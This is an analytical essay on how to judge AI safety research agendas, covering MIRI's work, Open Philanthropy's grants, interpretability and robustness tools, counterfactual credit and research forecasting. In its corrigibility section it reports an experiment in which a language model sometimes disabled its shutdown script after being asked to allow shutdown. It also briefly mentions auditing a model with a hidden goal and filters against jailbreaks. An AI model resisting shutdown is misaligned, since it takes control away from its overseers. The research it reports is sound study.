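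Dewey's 10% was the chance that a mature theory would help, so a funder would also have to estimate how likely researchers were to produce one. If they had a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that agent foundations would succeed would be only 2%. Even 2% could justify a small programme if the danger was serious enough, and Dewey was glad to fund some of this work. He thought MIRI's size at the time, with a budget of roughly $2 million a year, was about right.

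### More money, less to see

Open Philanthropy increased its support three months later. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. The funder was still skeptical overall, but it now thought the case for a small chance of very large benefits was much stronger. These were its grants for MIRI's general expenses:

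| Year | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year, with renewal likely |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

The grants total about $14.6 million, more than half of it from the last one. MIRI (2020) announced that grant in April 2020 and expected it, together with the rest of the 2019 money, to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. Eight months later, Soares said the private programme had largely failed.

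Logical induction, a public result, had persuaded Open Philanthropy to increase its support just as MIRI was turning to other work. The 2017 directions were MIRI's largest focus over the next few years. This was not improper, because the grants were for general support and MIRI had announced the change. But logical induction was no longer a good guide to what most of a donor's money would fund.

Open Philanthropy left the amounts of its last two grants to a committee. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it said only that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and it said the same in 2020. The committee may have had good private reasons, but Open Philanthropy published much less of its reasoning as the grants grew, so the $500,000 grant is far easier to judge than the $7.7 million one.

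Richard Ngo thinks that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much too little money. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) points out that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. He thinks Open Philanthropy relied too much on prestige, and that MIRI should have received far more for its early warnings about AI. Ngo now works on agent foundations, so he has an interest in the answer, but he says he was fairly dismissive of the field during his first five years in AI safety.

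Prestige clearly had some influence, since Dewey counted the lack of support among AI researchers against the work twice, as evidence about its quality and because it meant fewer people would join the field. But Ngo presents the second point as Dewey's main reason for not giving more, and leaves out Dewey's more basic doubt about whether the theory would apply to real systems. MIRI's early warnings are also better evidence that it could foresee a danger than that it knew how to prevent one. MIRI's spending still grew, from about $2 million in 2016 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, and the largest share of its attention went to the programme that failed.

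### When the time available shrinks

By early 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its top priorities. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that politicians and the public had become much more willing to discuss the danger from AI since the release of ChatGPT. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AI that roughly matches human abilities within nine years. At least one staff member disagreed with the new priorities and thought MIRI was still better suited to research.

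A change like this is weak evidence that the original research was a mistake. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of working out if researchers have 20 years to develop it. In 2014 a supporter thinks there is a 60% chance that researchers will have that long, which gives the theory a 6% chance of working out in time. Nine years later, rapid progress in AI has lowered the supporter's estimate from 60% to 15%, and the theory's chance has fallen to 1.5%. The theory is no worse than it was, but the supporter now has a good reason to work on something else.

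A fair judge would use the timelines that were reasonable when the work began. In 2014 many well-informed people expected smarter-than-human AI to be decades away, and Soares and Fallenstein took that possibility seriously. Their confidence that the research would help equally well on a short timeline is harder to defend. If powerful AI came in ten years, developers would probably build it with methods already in use, and nobody had shown that the theory applied to those methods. Open Philanthropy's advisers had noticed this by 2016, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

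Long-term theory can also produce useful results along the way, so nobody has to wait 50 years to judge it. Dewey, for example, said he would be more confident if this kind of theory were used to explain or repair an existing AI system. Solving a problem its creators had not been thinking about would also count. By these standards, logical induction was better evidence for the mathematics than for the practical goal.

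### The argument about agent foundations now

The most common complaint is that the theory has little to do with the AI systems people build. Even an early contributor to agent foundations made this complaint, commenting on Ngo's essay in August 2026 that the work was "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" without much connection to aligning current AI. Another commenter thought that intelligence is probably too complicated for a simple theory like those in physics, so any such theory would leave out too much.

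Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about living things before Darwin. As with his earlier defense of curiosity, his examples come from fields where somebody did find a simple theory, and he acknowledges that other fields have no such theory. Another commenter gave a better reply, which is that very few people have looked for a simple theory of intelligence, compared with the huge effort put into improving deep learning. That makes the lack of success so far less informative, though it doesn't make success likely.

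One theorist whom MIRI used to fund has defended the agenda's goals and blamed MIRI for much of the disappointment. The theorist argues that any serious attempt to align AI will need a mathematical understanding of agents, but that MIRI paid too little attention to existing research, particularly in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. The theorist also says that MIRI was poorly organized and insular, and that when it more or less declared defeat, many people assumed nobody else could succeed with a similar approach.

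This explanation predates the failure, though it could be convenient for anyone who wants to continue the work. Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 about MIRI's limited contact with academic research and its lack of experience with machine learning. If the complaint is right, MIRI's record is a poor test of what a better-connected group could do. But such a group should then be able to show some results, and its supporters can't keep blaming MIRI's habits if it doesn't.

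By 2026 some supporters wanted to use the theory differently. In a second *What just happened?* essay, Ngo says his impression is that both MIRI and Christiano had treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a safe AI system from scratch. He hopes instead to use it to align neural networks that companies would build anyway. If anyone can do this, it would remove much of the objection about deep learning. For Ngo, agent foundations also includes research that uses causal diagrams to define what an agent is, and some work on how several agents interact. A commenter who likes this research said it was not yet ready for use in real AI systems.

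Better AI theorem-proving should help with some of this work, such as checking whether an algorithm meets the logical induction test or looking for a faster one that does. It may not help with the hardest part, because people would still have to decide whether the test captures what they mean by good reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they thought nobody could safely hand over to machines, because it is risky to delegate a task before you understand exactly what you are asking for.

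### What outsiders can conclude about private research

Because of MIRI's secrecy, reviewers lack most of the evidence they would normally use. Nobody outside MIRI can check what the 2017 programme predicted, which experiments it ran, or whether a similar idea might work with better execution. Outsiders can therefore learn even less from MIRI's failure than from Redwood's, and another group could now spend years on the same idea without knowing that MIRI had already tried it.

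The people with the most information and the strongest reasons to believe in the programme stopped making it their main work after about three years, which is decent evidence that it was going badly by their own standards. They had just received their largest grant, so no donor forced them to stop. But they thought little time was left, so they may have abandoned an approach they would have continued if they had expected to have another 30 years.

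Soares's reasons for secrecy are hard to test, though they were not foolish. Secrecy was sensible if MIRI's private ideas really were dangerous, but it mostly protected them from criticism if they were merely unfinished. Only somebody who has seen the ideas can say which was true. MIRI could have shown them to a few trusted outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, as it had done with logical induction in 2016, and let those outsiders publish a general verdict. Even a short report would have been far more useful to donors than another year of assurances.

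### Agent foundations on the four questions

Success might have helped, but MIRI had trouble explaining how. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the work, and fell back on a simple one about the value of understanding what you are building. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* was still trying to identify the possible arguments in June 2020, six years after Soares and Fallenstein published the agenda. A good argument may have existed, but supporters of a long and difficult programme should be able to state theirs clearly.

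The research was unlikely to succeed, but at first it cost little. A few mathematicians were working on questions that hardly anyone else was studying, and most of these mathematicians would have been less useful as machine learning engineers. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an August 2017 commentary, made a similar case, noting that MIRI's research rested on assumptions that no other group was exploring. This argument works only for a small programme.

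Researchers could tell whether their proofs were correct, but they had no agreed way to tell whether the theory was becoming more useful. Soares wanted to make people less confused about intelligence, and pointed out that such progress tends to sound obvious once stated. Hindsight bias would have this effect, and it may have made some of MIRI's work look more trivial than it was. MIRI would therefore have benefited from writing down beforehand what it was confused about. It did so for logical uncertainty, the problem on which its progress is easiest to see.

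As for whether effort followed the evidence, agent foundations never grew very large, and MIRI put more of its effort elsewhere from 2017. Critics could reasonably fault the agenda's supporters for connecting the theory to machine learning too late. On balance, the agenda was a reasonable long shot for a handful of people, and it is too early to call it a failure because some of them are still working on it.

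### The private programme on the four questions

The private programme had a clearer but more demanding route to success. A way to build powerful AI that people could understand would have been valuable if AI companies had used it. But Soares said MIRI was not trying to match ordinary machine learning on speed or ease of use. Companies in a race would have had strong reasons to keep using neural networks, so even a technical success might have changed little. Someone could have raised this objection in 2018 without knowing any of the private results.

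Outsiders can't say much about the odds of success, but a low estimate seems like the only sensible one. MIRI was a small organization trying to find an alternative to the most successful method in AI, and Soares himself warned that many ways of attempting this were doomed. He believed MIRI's way had a chance, but he gave no figure and did not reveal the ideas his belief depended on.

MIRI's leaders noticed that progress was too slow and said so plainly, which many research groups do not do, but they apparently had no way to test why. After three years of work, Soares could not rule out bad execution, a hard problem or a bad theory as the cause, and each would require a different next step. More outside criticism might have helped to distinguish between them, but getting less of it was one of the drawbacks he had accepted in 2018.

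The programme's leaders expanded it quickly before it had produced anything that outsiders could assess, then cut it back within about a year of first reporting disappointing results. Cutting it back looks like a good decision. Expanding it may have been sensible too, if the early private results were as promising as Soares thought, but nobody outside MIRI has the evidence to say so. This record doesn't justify calling the programme either misdirected or a reasonable bet.

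## What abandoned work leaves behind, and what would have happened without it

MIRI's private programme left outsiders almost nothing they could use. Researchers on the other agendas published software, trained people and came up with ideas that others adopted. Defenders often point to these by-products when somebody calls the main work a failure. Many are clearly useful, but the same people and money would have produced something elsewhere, so an agenda deserves credit only for what it produced beyond that.

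### Software that people still use

TransformerLens is a free library for studying how language models work internally. Researchers can use it to record a model's activations as it processes text, then change or delete some of them to see how the output changes. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding hardly any public software for this kind of work. He and his colleagues used it in their study of the network that had learned modular addition.

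The TransformerLens library kept growing after DeepMind gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) reports that the April 2026 version supports about 9,000 models across 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2. Earlier versions required someone to rewrite each new architecture by hand, whereas the new one leaves the original model unchanged and adds a common set of controls. The library can be useful even to researchers who don't believe in full reverse-engineering, because probing and steering also start from a model's activations.

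Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, is harder to assess. It supplied the SAEs for all three of the negative results of early 2025. In December 2025, nine months after lowering the priority of SAE research, the team released a much larger collection. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change of priorities but expresses hope that other people will find the SAEs useful. According to Google DeepMind (2025), producing the larger collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

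Other researchers soon used the new collection. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses it to study what changes inside a model when developers train it further. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the automatic labels on SAE items still fit when a text is reworded or appears in another language or script. This second study is useful mainly to people who already work with SAEs, since nobody would have needed to check the labels if SAEs had never become popular. A tool that saves researchers time is only as valuable as the research they do with it, so heavy use within the original agenda is weak evidence that the agenda was worthwhile.

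Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, is easier to credit because its uses have changed so much. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts that the site began in 2023 as a reference for the individual neurons of GPT-2, a small model. It soon included a computer game in which players wrote explanations of what neurons responded to. They wrote more than 10,000, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game because it served only one narrow research question, and rebuilt the site for researchers in general.

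Anthropic later chose Neuronpedia to host the public interface for a method of tracing a model's intermediate steps (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). By November 2026 the site also hosted several methods that do not use SAEs, and had just added data on 8.6 million ordinary neurons (Neuronpedia, 2026). So it would keep much of its value even if everyone stopped using SAEs.

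The image-robustness researchers left tools and records that their critics can use. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides the defended networks along with the leaderboard, which also records each network's design, year and accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel, an outsider, used these records to work out how much of that accuracy 186 defended networks had lost on four versions of the problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the defended networks averaged 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design.

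AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the leaderboard, is also used outside research on defenses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) examines how well models protect their training data, and measures each model's vulnerability to adversarial examples by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images. Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, someone who has never designed an attack can run it without making the mistakes that invalidated the results of many defense papers.

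### Where the people went

Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of one of the two 2023 papers that introduced SAEs for language models. Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, also worked on *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied SAEs to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham later led *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which concerns filters that stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, such as with biological weapons.

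Those filters use linear probes, the simple method that beat SAEs in DeepMind's test. For one Gemma model, the paper calculates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model that reads the same text. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also cites a 2025 paper by Cunningham and others on filters that save compute by reusing a model's activations. Working on SAEs is good practice for training probes, since both involve finding useful directions in activations, but many people learn to train probes without working on SAEs.

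Several people from the other cases later worked on the same project. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Subhash Kantamneni had led the comparison on 113 tasks in which SAEs did poorly. The team also included Daniel Ziegler, who had led Redwood's injury classifier project, and Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher.

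The SAE users who looked for the hidden goal in Sam Marks and colleagues' model could search its training documents. AI agents using the new method can find the cause of the model's misbehavior without those documents. The method's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, so investigators have to look for recurring themes and check them in other ways.

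Two careers from image robustness are also well documented. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains why he left Google DeepMind after seven years there and at Google Brain, one of its predecessors. He joined Anthropic to continue his work on adversarial machine learning, partly because he wanted to influence the design of leading models before their release. Maksym Andriushchenko, who co-created RobustBench and an attack that became part of AutoAttack, now leads an AI safety and alignment group in Tübingen. According to Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*, he also led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and several leading AI companies have used benchmarks he co-wrote.

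Buck Shlegeris is the clearest example from MIRI besides Hubinger. He worked there before joining Redwood, and now studies fairly cheap precautions that AI companies could take against their own models. That work has little in common with a search for a replacement for gradient descent. MIRI may have given him a way of thinking about the danger, but outsiders know too little about his work there to say which skills he took with him.

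These people are easy to trace because they did well. Others must have spent years on the same agendas and then left the field, or found that nobody wanted what they had learned, but no institute's website has a page about them. A list of successful alumni can show that an agenda did not ruin their careers, but not that it helped them, since able people tend to do well after leaving many kinds of job.

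### An idea that survived the mathematics

Agent foundations gave later researchers the idea of corrigibility, which means that a system does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein made it part of the agenda, and in 2015 they published a paper on it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. To see the difficulty, suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for being switched off. If disabling the switch lowers its score by only 1, it does better by disabling the switch than by being switched off, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

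One proposed remedy is to give the machine a reward of 10 for being switched off as well. It then gains nothing by disabling the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to make sure any new machine it builds has one. The four researchers found that none of the remedies they considered did everything they wanted.

Ten years later, people could run experiments on the question. Nanda's team at DeepMind studied a situation in which a language model, partway through a series of math problems, learns that it will be shut down before it finishes. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

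The experiment took its question from agent foundations but used none of the field's mathematics. Stephen Omohundro had already raised part of that question in 2008, when he argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves. MIRI's researchers separated the problem of switching a machine off from the broader worry about self-preservation, named it and showed why simple fixes fail. That probably helped people start testing for the problem sooner. Without that work, someone would probably still have thought to test for the problem once models could edit the scripts that controlled them.

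### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

An agenda's net contribution is what it produced minus what the same people and money would have produced in their best alternative use. The easiest way to estimate it is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agenda.

Suppose an agenda fails but leaves behind a tool that saves 200 researchers two weeks each per year, a total of 400 weeks, or about eight researcher-years. The tool is used for five years before something better replaces it, so it saves about 40 researcher-years in all. Without the agenda, another group would have released an equally good tool one year later, which would have saved about 32 researcher-years before being replaced at the same time. The agenda therefore deserves credit for the one extra year of use, or about eight researcher-years.

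Without the agenda, its staff would also have done something else. Suppose their best alternative project would have been worth five researcher-years to the field:

| Value in researcher-years | With the agenda | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 40 | 32 |
| The alternative project | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 37 |

Supporters could truthfully say that the agenda's tool saved 40 years of work, but the agenda's net contribution was three years. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the alternative project had been worth 10 years, the net contribution would have been −2, leaving the field slightly worse off. If the rival tool had taken three years to appear instead of one, the net contribution would have been 19.

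Nanda modeled the core features of TransformerLens on Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built inside Anthropic by 2021. The design already existed, and Nanda added a version that anyone could use. In 2024, researchers at Stanford released pyvene, a library with overlapping functions. This suggests that without TransformerLens, outsiders might have waited about two years for a similar tool, although the Stanford group may have built pyvene partly because interpretability had become popular, with help from TransformerLens.

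The delay for AutoAttack might have been longer. Researchers knew by 2017 that people were testing defenses badly, but no standard set of attacks was widely used until AutoAttack appeared in 2020. This was probably because building one was less rewarding than publishing a new attack or defense, and that would have been just as true in 2021.

### Why the alternative is hard to know

Researchers may be less effective at the work that looks more valuable. Suppose machine learning research is twice as useful as agent foundations, but a mathematician would do it only 40% as well as someone trained for it. Moving the mathematician to machine learning would then produce 80% as much value as leaving them in agent foundations. After a few years of retraining, the move might produce more value, so the comparison also depends on how long the mathematician would stay in machine learning.

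Carlini's account of his move to Anthropic is unusual because he lists his alternatives, which for most researchers are not publicly known. He could have started a security nonprofit, which funders were interested in supporting, and he briefly considered becoming a professor. He chose Anthropic partly because he thinks he is better at technical work than at advising other people. A critic who wanted to know what he gave up could at least start with these two options.

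Some agendas bring in people who would not otherwise have worked in the field. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, had been an engineer at Apple and had founded a privacy company. Jonah Larson, who became the main maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, had spent ten years writing business software and heard about interpretability from a former colleague. Nanda has also trained many newcomers. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) advertises a fellowship with Nanda and mentions that many past participants had no research experience.

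Newcomers like these probably would not have done safety research otherwise, so AI safety loses little when they join an agenda, though society still loses the other useful work they would have done. An agenda that attracts many beginners may also attract people who would have done better work elsewhere in the same field. If interpretability is too popular, as Nanda suspects, his success in recruiting people to it could count against the agenda.

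Google DeepMind's interpretability team shows what such a diversion can look like. An early 2024 progress update listed the team's two main goals as making SAEs work on larger models and doing more basic research on SAEs. By the end of 2025, the team was testing simple methods on problems that matter directly for safety. It could have started some of this sooner, but the worrying behavior it now studies was much rarer in the models of 2024. Its best alternative at the time was therefore less valuable than its present work would suggest, and using that work as the comparison would overstate what the SAE research displaced because of hindsight.

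### What near-miss applicants show

Economists can partly observe what would have happened without a grant when a funder ranks applications by score and funds only those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are very similar, so a later difference between the two groups probably comes from the grant.

In 2011, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied the effect of standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health, worth about $1.7 million each. They estimated that a grant led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. They attributed the small effect to rejected applicants usually finding money elsewhere and continuing their research. A funder that claimed credit for everything its researchers published would therefore have greatly exaggerated its contribution.

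In 2019 Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared junior scientists who had narrowly missed a grant with those who had narrowly won one from the same funder. Those who missed were more likely to disappear permanently from the funder's records, but the ones who continued later did better, on average, than the narrow winners. The researchers thought that the departure of weaker scientists could not fully explain this, and that an early setback may have improved the work of those who stayed.

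In 2017 an AI safety group like MIRI had few other large funders to turn to, so a grant probably changed more for it than for a medical researcher who could apply to several agencies. The studies also count publications and citations, which would not show whether a rejected applicant had switched to a better topic. The studies are most useful as a warning that a grant can be responsible for only a small fraction of what its recipients produce. A safety funder with enough applicants could run the same comparison on its own decisions.

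### Two teams with the same idea

When two groups invent the same thing independently, either could have stopped without the world losing much. Cunningham's team and a team at Anthropic both introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models in the autumn of 2023, as agarriga recounts, and their papers came out within weeks of each other. If Anthropic had never started, people would still have had the method that year.

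The same field produced another near-simultaneous invention in 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that while writing their paper, they learned that Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method. Two such cases in three years suggest that several groups are usually close to the next step.

Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence that the whole agenda was replaceable. Both 2023 teams were trying to interpret language models and responding to the superposition hypothesis. If nobody had pursued interpretability, neither team would have existed. Removing one of them might have delayed the field by a few weeks, but removing both, along with everyone they had learned from, could have delayed it by years. A critic who argues from the two papers that SAE research as a whole contributed nothing is confusing the replaceability of one team with that of the agenda.

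A second team that reaches the same result independently makes it more believable and may develop it differently. Anthropic's first paper was more replaceable than its second, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic could do that because it owned the model, and Cunningham's original group could not have done it from outside.

Replaceable teams do waste some effort, since each could have worked on something the others were neglecting. Groups that know they are close can divide the work instead. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research worked together on tracing circuits, and four of the teams divided up the building and testing of eleven versions of one component. Lin thinks a single team would surely have been slower, and dividing the work also kept the teams from repeating each other's work.

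### Should MIRI have started on deep learning?

Critics of agent foundations often think that MIRI should have worked on the kind of AI people were actually building, and that it would then have been ready when deep learning took over. A small group that produced concrete results early could have attracted more researchers, money and respect. It could also have built datasets and benchmarks, which often remain useful for years longer than the methods they were first used to test.

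It is equally plausible that an early start would have gone badly. In 2010 the leading AI systems did not use deep learning, which made its breakthrough in image recognition two years later. A group committed to making the best systems of 2010 safe might have looked foolish by 2015, with a staff trained in the wrong methods and used to defending them. It might also have discouraged others from trying. Some people cite nanotechnology as a warning. They think its early success brought in so much money that established scientists took over the name and pushed out Eric Drexler, who had made the field famous.

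Both stories are easy to invent and neither can be checked, but MIRI's choice is easier to judge at a specific date. Following the critics' advice in 2010 would have required MIRI to guess which of several approaches would win, but by 2016 it no longer did. Open Philanthropy's advisers were already discussing AI built with deep learning, and MIRI published a second agenda that year about aligning systems based on machine learning. MIRI therefore knew about the alternative and could have pursued it, but it put most of its growth into the private programme.

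The staff's skills also make the later date more convincing. The private programme's programmers could have moved to machine learning much more easily than the mathematicians working on agent foundations. The private programme therefore probably displaced more valuable work than agent foundations did, even though agent foundations has received most of the criticism.

This does not show that MIRI would have done well at deep learning. Redwood hired capable people, chose a practical machine learning project in 2021, and still learned little from its first attempt. A fair estimate of what MIRI would have achieved has to include a good chance of similar disappointment. Critics who compare MIRI's record with an imaginary success set a standard that hardly any real group could meet.

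### Can by-products excuse anything?

A few clever people paid to work on almost anything for three years will probably write some software, train some students and coin a useful term. These by-products can't justify an agenda on their own, because then no agenda could ever be a mistake. Someone could defend even an astrology institute by pointing out that its staff had become very good at statistics.

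The objection is right about lists of by-products. Suppose 95% of well-chosen agendas leave behind a tool that somebody uses, and so do 90% of badly chosen ones. A reviewer who is 50% confident that an agenda was well chosen should become only about 51% confident after learning that it left such a tool. Suppose instead that 40% of well-chosen agendas and 10% of badly chosen ones leave a tool that people with quite different aims adopt. Learning of that kind of tool should raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 80%. These figures are made up, but they show why it matters who uses a tool and for what.

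Comparing abandoned work with its alternative removes most of the remaining excuse for it, because the alternative would have had by-products too. If DeepMind's team had spent 2024 on linear probes, it would have released code for probes and trained people to use them. The experience its researchers gained from SAEs should therefore count only to the extent that it was better than what they would have gained from probes. Defenders usually skip this comparison because they can't see the by-products of a project that never happened.

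AutoAttack and RobustBench do well when judged this way. People outside the original agenda use them, and nobody had supplied a widely used alternative in the three years of bad testing that came before. A researcher with no stake in the defenses also used the records to show the defenses' drawbacks. Neuronpedia does well too, because researchers now use it for methods that its creator could not have planned for in 2023.

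The case for Gemma Scope is weaker. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, call SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors", and describe using SAE features to monitor further transcripts. This is good evidence that Anthropic, which has other methods, still finds SAEs worth using. But those SAEs are Anthropic's own, and most of the published work with Gemma Scope is by people who were already studying SAEs. DeepMind's collection may have saved them a great deal of computing. It may also have kept some of them working on SAEs longer than they should have, because the SAEs were free and ready to use.

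DeepMind made Gemma Scope for other researchers from the start, and Nanda wrote TransformerLens with outsiders in mind, so both tools count in favour of the original decisions to build them. Nobody at MIRI in 2014 could have counted on language models one day being able to edit their own shutdown scripts. The later experiments therefore add little to the case for having funded work on corrigibility, though they are a good reason to be glad that somebody had thought about it.

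## How to judge research with less help from hindsight

Forecasts written down before the work begins make it much easier to settle whether a failure was foreseeable. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed that social scientists routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before running it. They argued that hindsight bias makes it hard for researchers to say truthfully what they had expected once they know the results.

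The three economists later launched the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for collecting forecasts. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, a research team posts a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters predict the results without seeing one another's answers. The team can compare the forecasts with its results later, or use the forecasts beforehand to decide what to measure. By January 2025 the platform had hosted 100 projects and collected over 53,000 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. The *Journal of Development Economics* now encourages its Registered Report authors to post their studies there before they have any data.

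Advance forecasts could also make negative results easier to publish, because a study that finds no effect is clearly informative if most experts had predicted a large one.

### How well experts predict research

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, checked the forecasts for the 66 projects whose results they had. The average forecast was a good guide to the result, although forecasters tended to overestimate how well treatments would work. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

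For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how well 15 treatments, including various payments, would motivate people to work at a task. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were not more accurate. A funder would therefore do better to average several opinions than to ask the most eminent person available. A critic's eminence is also not a good reason to believe that they would have foreseen a failure.

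AI researchers do not seem to find prediction any easier. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave 25 specialists in language processing pairs of ideas from recent papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, about the same as chance. A language model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, was right on 29.

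The model got only seven more pairs right than the specialists, who spent about nine minutes on each pair, so this does not prove that the model is better. But the model was also right on 77% of a much larger set of 1,585 pairs. Published work apparently contained clues about which ideas would succeed, and the specialists mostly missed them. So a failure can be predictable from the evidence even when hardly any competent person would have predicted it.

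We also have an advance forecast for image robustness, one of the agendas already discussed. In August 2021, forecasters in a contest with cash prizes predicted that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 70.4% by the following June. The best result was 66.6%, which was within the range they thought possible. Still, their forecast is better evidence that the slowdown was not obvious in advance than anyone's later recollection.

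### Scoring a sceptic and an enthusiast

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts was:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast give these chances of success for five agendas, and only agenda D succeeds:

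| Agenda | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | Failed |
| B | 5% | 20% | Failed |
| C | 5% | 40% | Failed |
| D | 5% | 70% | Succeeded |
| E | 5% | 30% | Failed |

Both the sceptic and the enthusiast expected agenda A to fail, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now be only about 58% confident that the sceptic's figure for A was the right one, even though the sceptic's score on A alone (0.0025) looks far better than the enthusiast's (0.09).

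Over the five agendas, the sceptic averages 0.18 and the enthusiast 0.09. The enthusiast was too hopeful about four of them but picked out the one that worked. Giving every agenda a 20% chance would have scored 0.16, which is better than the sceptic did.

Even five agendas are too few to show which forecaster is better. If D had failed too, the sceptic would have averaged 0.0025 and the enthusiast 0.17, so the comparison depends on a single result. If the agendas were independent and each had the 5% chance of success the sceptic gave it, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one of the five succeeded. Without the rest of a forecaster's record, one correct doubt, such as Hendrycks's about reverse-engineering networks, is therefore weak evidence of good judgment.

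Open Philanthropy, the funder that reviewed MIRI, keeps a record like this for its own staff, who attach predictions to their grants, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports an average score of 0.217 on 743 predictions, only somewhat better than always saying 50%. Events that staff had called at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight such predictions. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, so their true accuracy could be worse.

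Forecasts about whole agendas are harder to score because agendas last so long. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to judge. "Interpretability will not work out" is also too vague. A forecaster could instead predict that a probe built on sparse autoencoder features will beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts by the end of 2024.

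Stephen Casper, a critic of Anthropic's interpretability research, made fairly specific predictions of this kind. On May 5, 2024, he listed ten things the company's next SAE paper might do. For example, he gave a 99% chance that people would look at the inputs that activate SAE items and judge whether they made sense. According to the Manifold forecasting question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, the first three clearly happened and the others did not. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper wrote that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. So even a critic had expected more from the paper, and nobody could have established that by asking critics in 2026.

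### Sending an AI system back to an earlier date

Most old agendas have no recorded forecasts, so a reviewer has to reconstruct what a sensible person would have thought at the time. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can make research judgments from the evidence available at a past date. Its 500 tasks cover four areas of AI research, including language-model agents and image generation. Each task has a cutoff date in late 2025 or, for some tasks, at a conference deadline. The system can search only a library of papers published before the cutoff.

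The tasks come in four kinds, with 125 of each: predicting which research direction will gain momentum, identifying the main obstacle in an area, ranking options for a research team, and choosing a suitable conference for a project. Tian's team compared the systems' answers with reference answers based partly on papers published after the cutoff.

They tested four language models, both alone and within more elaborate systems, including three kinds of research agent that gather and weigh evidence in several steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models alone scored between 0.586 and 0.634 for agreement with later developments. The best agent for each model scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the model alone. A program trained to imitate human ratings also rated the agents' answers as more persuasive, but a more persuasive answer was not necessarily a better forecast.

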